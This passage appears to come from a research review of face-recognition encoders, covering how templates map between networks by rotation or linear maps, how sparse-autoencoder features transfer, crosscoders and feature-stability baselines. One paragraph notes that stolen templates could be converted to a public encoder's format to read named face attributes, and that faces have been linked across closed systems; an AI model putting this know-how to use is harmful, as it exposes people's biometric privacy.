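For visible attributes, the type of network seems to matter less. Rubab and colleagues searched mapped templates with phrases such as "a photo of a man" and scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching face comes before every other face. On UTKFace, a dataset labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, two convolutional encoders scored 0.72 and 0.73, and two transformers scored 0.76 and 0.77. CLIP's own image vectors scored 0.77 and a random map scored 0.29. On CelebA's more varied attributes, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.54, and CLIP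 scored 0.56. AdaFace scored 0.51, which is further evidence against the claim by Manojlovska and colleagues that AdaFace discards much attribute information.

SCOUT's ADA-ViT has the same loss, architecture and training set as the transformer in the matched pair. To test FaceMINT's suggestion, researchers would mainly need to train an SAE on the matching ResNet, then have examiners name features from both encoders without knowing which one each feature came from. They should also use several separately trained networks of each architecture, since two networks could differ by chance.

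### Converting one encoder's templates into another's

The strongest evidence that findings could transfer comes from experiments without SAEs. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) tested four convolutional face encoders that differed in architecture, training data or both. They used 2,700 pairs of LFW photographs, each pair showing one person. They passed one photograph from each pair through encoder A and the other through encoder B, then fitted a matrix $M$ to map A's templates as closely as possible onto B's. They then compared A's mapped templates with B's original ones on new pairs.

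Each encoder on its own was 98.7% to 99.5% accurate. Comparisons between encoders were 98.1% to 99.0% accurate with the map and close to chance without it. The near-chance result confirms that the axes of separately trained encoders do not correspond.

High accuracy after mapping does not always mean that two networks represent the same things, as the same paper shows for ordinary image classifiers. Suppose two classifiers compute their class scores as $C_A f_A$ and $C_B f_B$, where $f$ is the vector of features and $C$ is the last layer. If the rows of $C_B$ are linearly independent, it has a pseudo-inverse $C_B^+$ with $C_B C_B^+=I$. The map $M=C_B^+C_A$ then gives

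$$C_B M f_A=C_B C_B^+ C_A f_A=C_A f_A$$

The combined system has the same accuracy as classifier A, even if B's features are random noise. The face experiment avoids this problem because it compares mapped templates with templates that encoder B produced. If B's templates were noise, the comparison would fail.

LFW is an easy test, so McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, used IJB-C instead, with ten convolutional encoders. They also tried maps restricted to rotations. They found the best rotation by multiplying the matrix of encoder A's templates by the matrix of encoder B's templates for the same photographs, factoring the product into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and combining the two rotations without the stretch. At an FMR of 1 in 100, the average FNMR was 4% within a single encoder, 5% across encoders with a linear map and 9%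 across encoders with a rotation.

Most of the difference between these encoders is therefore a change of axes. For many pairs, 256 photographs were enough to find a rotation almost as good as one fitted to all 11,856. But these rotations worked less well at stricter thresholds, especially when one of the encoders was weak.

One clear exception was an encoder that recognized people very well by itself but mapped poorly onto three of the weaker encoders. During training, it compared each photograph with a random tenth of the person centres instead of all of them. A nearly identical network that used all the centres mapped well, so a small change in training can affect compatibility without affecting accuracy.

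Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) tested a transformer, KPRPE, alongside three convolutional encoders in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*. They fitted maps between the encoders' embeddings on 70% of the people in a dataset and tested the maps on the other 30%. The table shows how often the nearest template from the other encoder belonged to the right person. CFP contains frontal photographs of 500 celebrities. For the last two columns, they fitted the maps on CFP and tested them on LFW.

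| Pair | CFP, no map | CFP, rotation | CFP, linear | LFW, rotation | LFW, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 0.6% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| AdaFace → KPRPE | 0.8% | 78.0% | 83.7% | 94.5% | 89.3% |
| KPRPE → MagFace | 0.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 95.1% | 86.8% |

Maps between convolutional networks and the transformer work, but less well than the one between ArcFace and AdaFace. For these pairs, linear maps did better than rotations on CFP but worse when tested on LFW. A linear map has 262,144 free parameters and a rotation has about half as many, so a linear map can more easily adapt to peculiarities of the photographs used to fit it. A rotation may therefore be the safer choice for carrying findings to new photographs.

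The similarity does not extend to every vision model. Rubab and colleagues also tested general image models and found that SAM, which was trained to outline objects, was the least compatible. Using a linear map from SAM to InternVL3, another general model, they matched 64% of photographs in the CFP dataset to the right person, but only 4% when they applied the same map to LFW.

### Carrying a dictionary vector across

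Suppose that encoder B's template for every photograph is an exact rotation of encoder A's, so that $y=Qx$. An SAE trained on encoder A rebuilds its templates as $\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i d_i$. Rotating both sides gives

$$Q\hat x=Qb+\sum_i f_i\,Qd_i$$

This is an SAE for encoder B, with dictionary vectors $Qd_i$ and the same code values $f_i$. It has the same reconstruction error because rotation preserves lengths. If the row of weights $w_i$ detects feature $i$, then $Qw_i$ detects it in encoder B, since $(Qw_i)\cdot(Qx)=w_i\cdot x$. Every feature would respond to the same photographs, and nobody would need to train a second SAE.

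Under a general linear map $M$, the vector that adds a feature and the weights that detect it change in different ways. The dictionary vector $d_i$ becomes $Md_i$, but the detection weights $w_i$ must become $(M^{-1})^\top w_i$ to keep the feature's activation the same. For example, if $M$ doubles the first coordinate and both $d$ and $w$ are (1, 1), the new dictionary vector is (2, 1) and the new weights are (0.5, 1). A template of (3, 1), which originally gives an activation of 4, becomes (6, 1), and the new weights again give 4. Using (2, 1) as the weights would give 13.

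This could make a closed commercial encoder easier to study. Researchers would need only its templates for a set of photographs, which they would also pass through a public encoder. It would also increase the privacy risk of named features, because an attacker could convert stolen templates to the format of a public encoder and run them through its SAE. McNeely-White and colleagues have already linked faces between two systems whose networks they could not access, using only templates from both. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) uses maps between networks to look for hidden manipulation.

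### What a good average fit can hide

Real encoders are only approximately rotations of each other, and the approximation may be worst for the rare features that FaceMINT names. Suppose templates have length one and a feature contributes a piece of length 0.3 to one photograph in 10,000. A map that lost this feature entirely would increase the average squared error by only

$$0.3^2\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.000009$$

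The photographs used to fit the map may include hardly any bindis. At this rate, 11,856 photographs would include about one, and 256 would probably include none. The map would still rotate the dictionary vector for bindis into the second encoder's space, because more common faces vary along the same 512 dimensions and determine the rotation. If the second encoder represents bindis differently relative to those faces, the rotated vector would point in the wrong direction, but the overall fit would hardly change.

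Matching accuracy is also an insensitive check on whether a map between networks preserves attributes such as gender. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, gender changed the similarity of two templates by only about 0.0045, so a map could scramble gender information and still match most people correctly.

Some fitting methods make the problem worse. Ridge regression, which keeps the entries of the map small, reduces the contribution of each principal direction of the source templates by the factor

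$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

Here $s$ is the sum of the squared components along that direction in the fitting data and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. With $\lambda=0.1$, a direction with $s=10$ keeps 99% of its contribution, but one with $s=0.1$ keeps only half. When Rubab and colleagues mapped templates to CLIP, ridge regression only lowered the accuracy of naming people. They attribute this to the loss of low-variance directions that hold fine details of identity.

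Transfer also depends on the photographs used to learn the map. When the map to CLIP was learned from CelebA instead of UTKFace, the attribute search score on UTKFace fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for KPRPE and from 0.73 to 0.37 for ArcFace. These drops may overstate the problem for maps between face encoders, which are much more like each other than like CLIP. Even so, a "bindi" vector carried across to a second encoder still needs testing there on photographs with and without bindis.

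### One SAE for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on several vision models with different architectures to learn a single set of concepts for all of them, instead of training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards.

A related design is the crosscoder. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, a crosscoder reads the activations of all the models for one input and produces a single sparse code. Each model has its own decoder, so for two face encoders the reconstructions would be

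$$\hat x=b^A+\sum_i z_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat y=b^B+\sum_i z_i\,d_i^B$$

Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors. The lengths of a feature's two dictionary vectors then indicate which model uses it. One score divides the length of $d_i^B$ by the sum of both lengths, so it is near 0 if only encoder A uses the feature, near 1 if only encoder B does, and 0.5 if both use it equally. Researchers would first have to scale all templates to the same length. Otherwise, because AdaFace (encoder A) templates have a length of about 20 and SwinFace (encoder B) templates about 1.4, a feature that contributed the same proportion to both would score about 0.07 and appear to belong only to AdaFace.

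The same paper warns that an L1 penalty can also make shared features look specific to one model. Suppose a feature should contribute 1 to encoder A's template and 0.4 to encoder B's, and the penalty equals the sum of the two contributions. Shrinkage halves the contribution to A, as in the earlier example. For B, the loss for a contribution $v$ is $(0.4-v)^2+v$. If contributions cannot be negative, this is smallest at $v=0$, so the feature disappears from B. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* uses BatchTopK to avoid this penalty.

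Researchers can also decide in advance that some features will be shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two types of language model, one of which sends each input through only some of its parts. It gives a fixed set of features the same dictionary vectors in both models and a sparsity penalty 10% to 20% as strong as that of the other features. The number of shared features in such a crosscoder therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice and isn't a direct measure of how similar the models are.

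### How much agreement to expect

Suppose researchers train separate SAEs on a ResNet and a transformer and find counterparts for 35% of the features. That figure has to be compared with the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network, because even those learn somewhat different features. If two SAEs for the ResNet shared only 40% of their features, 35% would be close to the best possible result. If they shared 80%, 35% would suggest a real difference between the two networks.

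The agreement between SAEs trained on the same model depends heavily on their settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on up to a billion tokens of text. After the longest training, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active features, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Longer training generally increased stability with 64 and 128 active features. If face templates behave similarly, FaceMINT's AdaFace SAE, which has 400 active features, might share almost as few features with a second AdaFace SAE as with a SwinFace SAE.

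The baseline should also be calculated separately for rare and common features. In the language models Gerasimov and colleagues studied, most of the unstable features responded to infrequent patterns. FaceMINT chose its named features from those active for at most one photograph in a thousand, so their baseline may be much lower than the average.

### The missing experiment

Rot and colleagues plan to examine whether different encoders represent an attribute such as a beard similarly. A convincing test would start with the matched ResNet and transformer, plus a second copy of each trained from different random weights. Training five SAEs per encoder with SCOUT's settings would take less than seven hours in total, but training the extra encoders would take much longer.

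They would then pass the same photographs, one per person, through every encoder and match features by how closely their activations correlate. This requires no map between the encoders. Glint360K has 360,000 people, enough for about 36 examples of a feature that is active for one photograph in 10,000. The comparisons would separate the possible causes of disagreement:

| SAEs compared | What differs |
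|---|---|
| Two SAEs for one encoder | Random seed of the SAE |
| SAEs for two copies of the ResNet | Random seeds of the SAE and the encoder |
| SAEs for the ResNet and the transformer | Random seeds and architecture |

Architecture would hardly matter if the shares of matching features were 50%, 45% and 44%, but many features would depend on it if the third share were 20%.

Researchers could use the same photographs to test whether the ResNet's dictionary vectors transfer to the transformer. They would fit a rotation between the two networks on photographs of one group of people, apply it to the ResNet's features, and check whether the rotated features respond to the same photographs of other people as the originals do. Comparing each rotated feature with its best match among the transformer's own SAE features would show whether training a new SAE is necessary. Editing caps or glasses out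 of photographs would then test whether the matching features respond to the same change.

### Iris, fingerprint and other biometrics

The experiments in FaceMINT cover only faces. Rot and colleagues suggest extending the library to the iris, the white of the eye, the area around the eye and the palm. Rubab and colleagues leave open whether linear maps also work between iris encoders or between fingerprint encoders.

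An SAE can work with any encoder that produces a fixed-length vector, so applying one to iris recognition would be easy, but naming the features would be harder. Most people can recognize a baseball cap but have no words for the differences between two irises, and CLIP probably learned few descriptions of them. Examiners would need expert knowledge or measurable properties, such as how far the pupil is open. The size of the dataset would also limit what they could find. In a collection of 100,000 images, a feature active for one image in 10,000 would have only ten examples, and several might come from the same eye.
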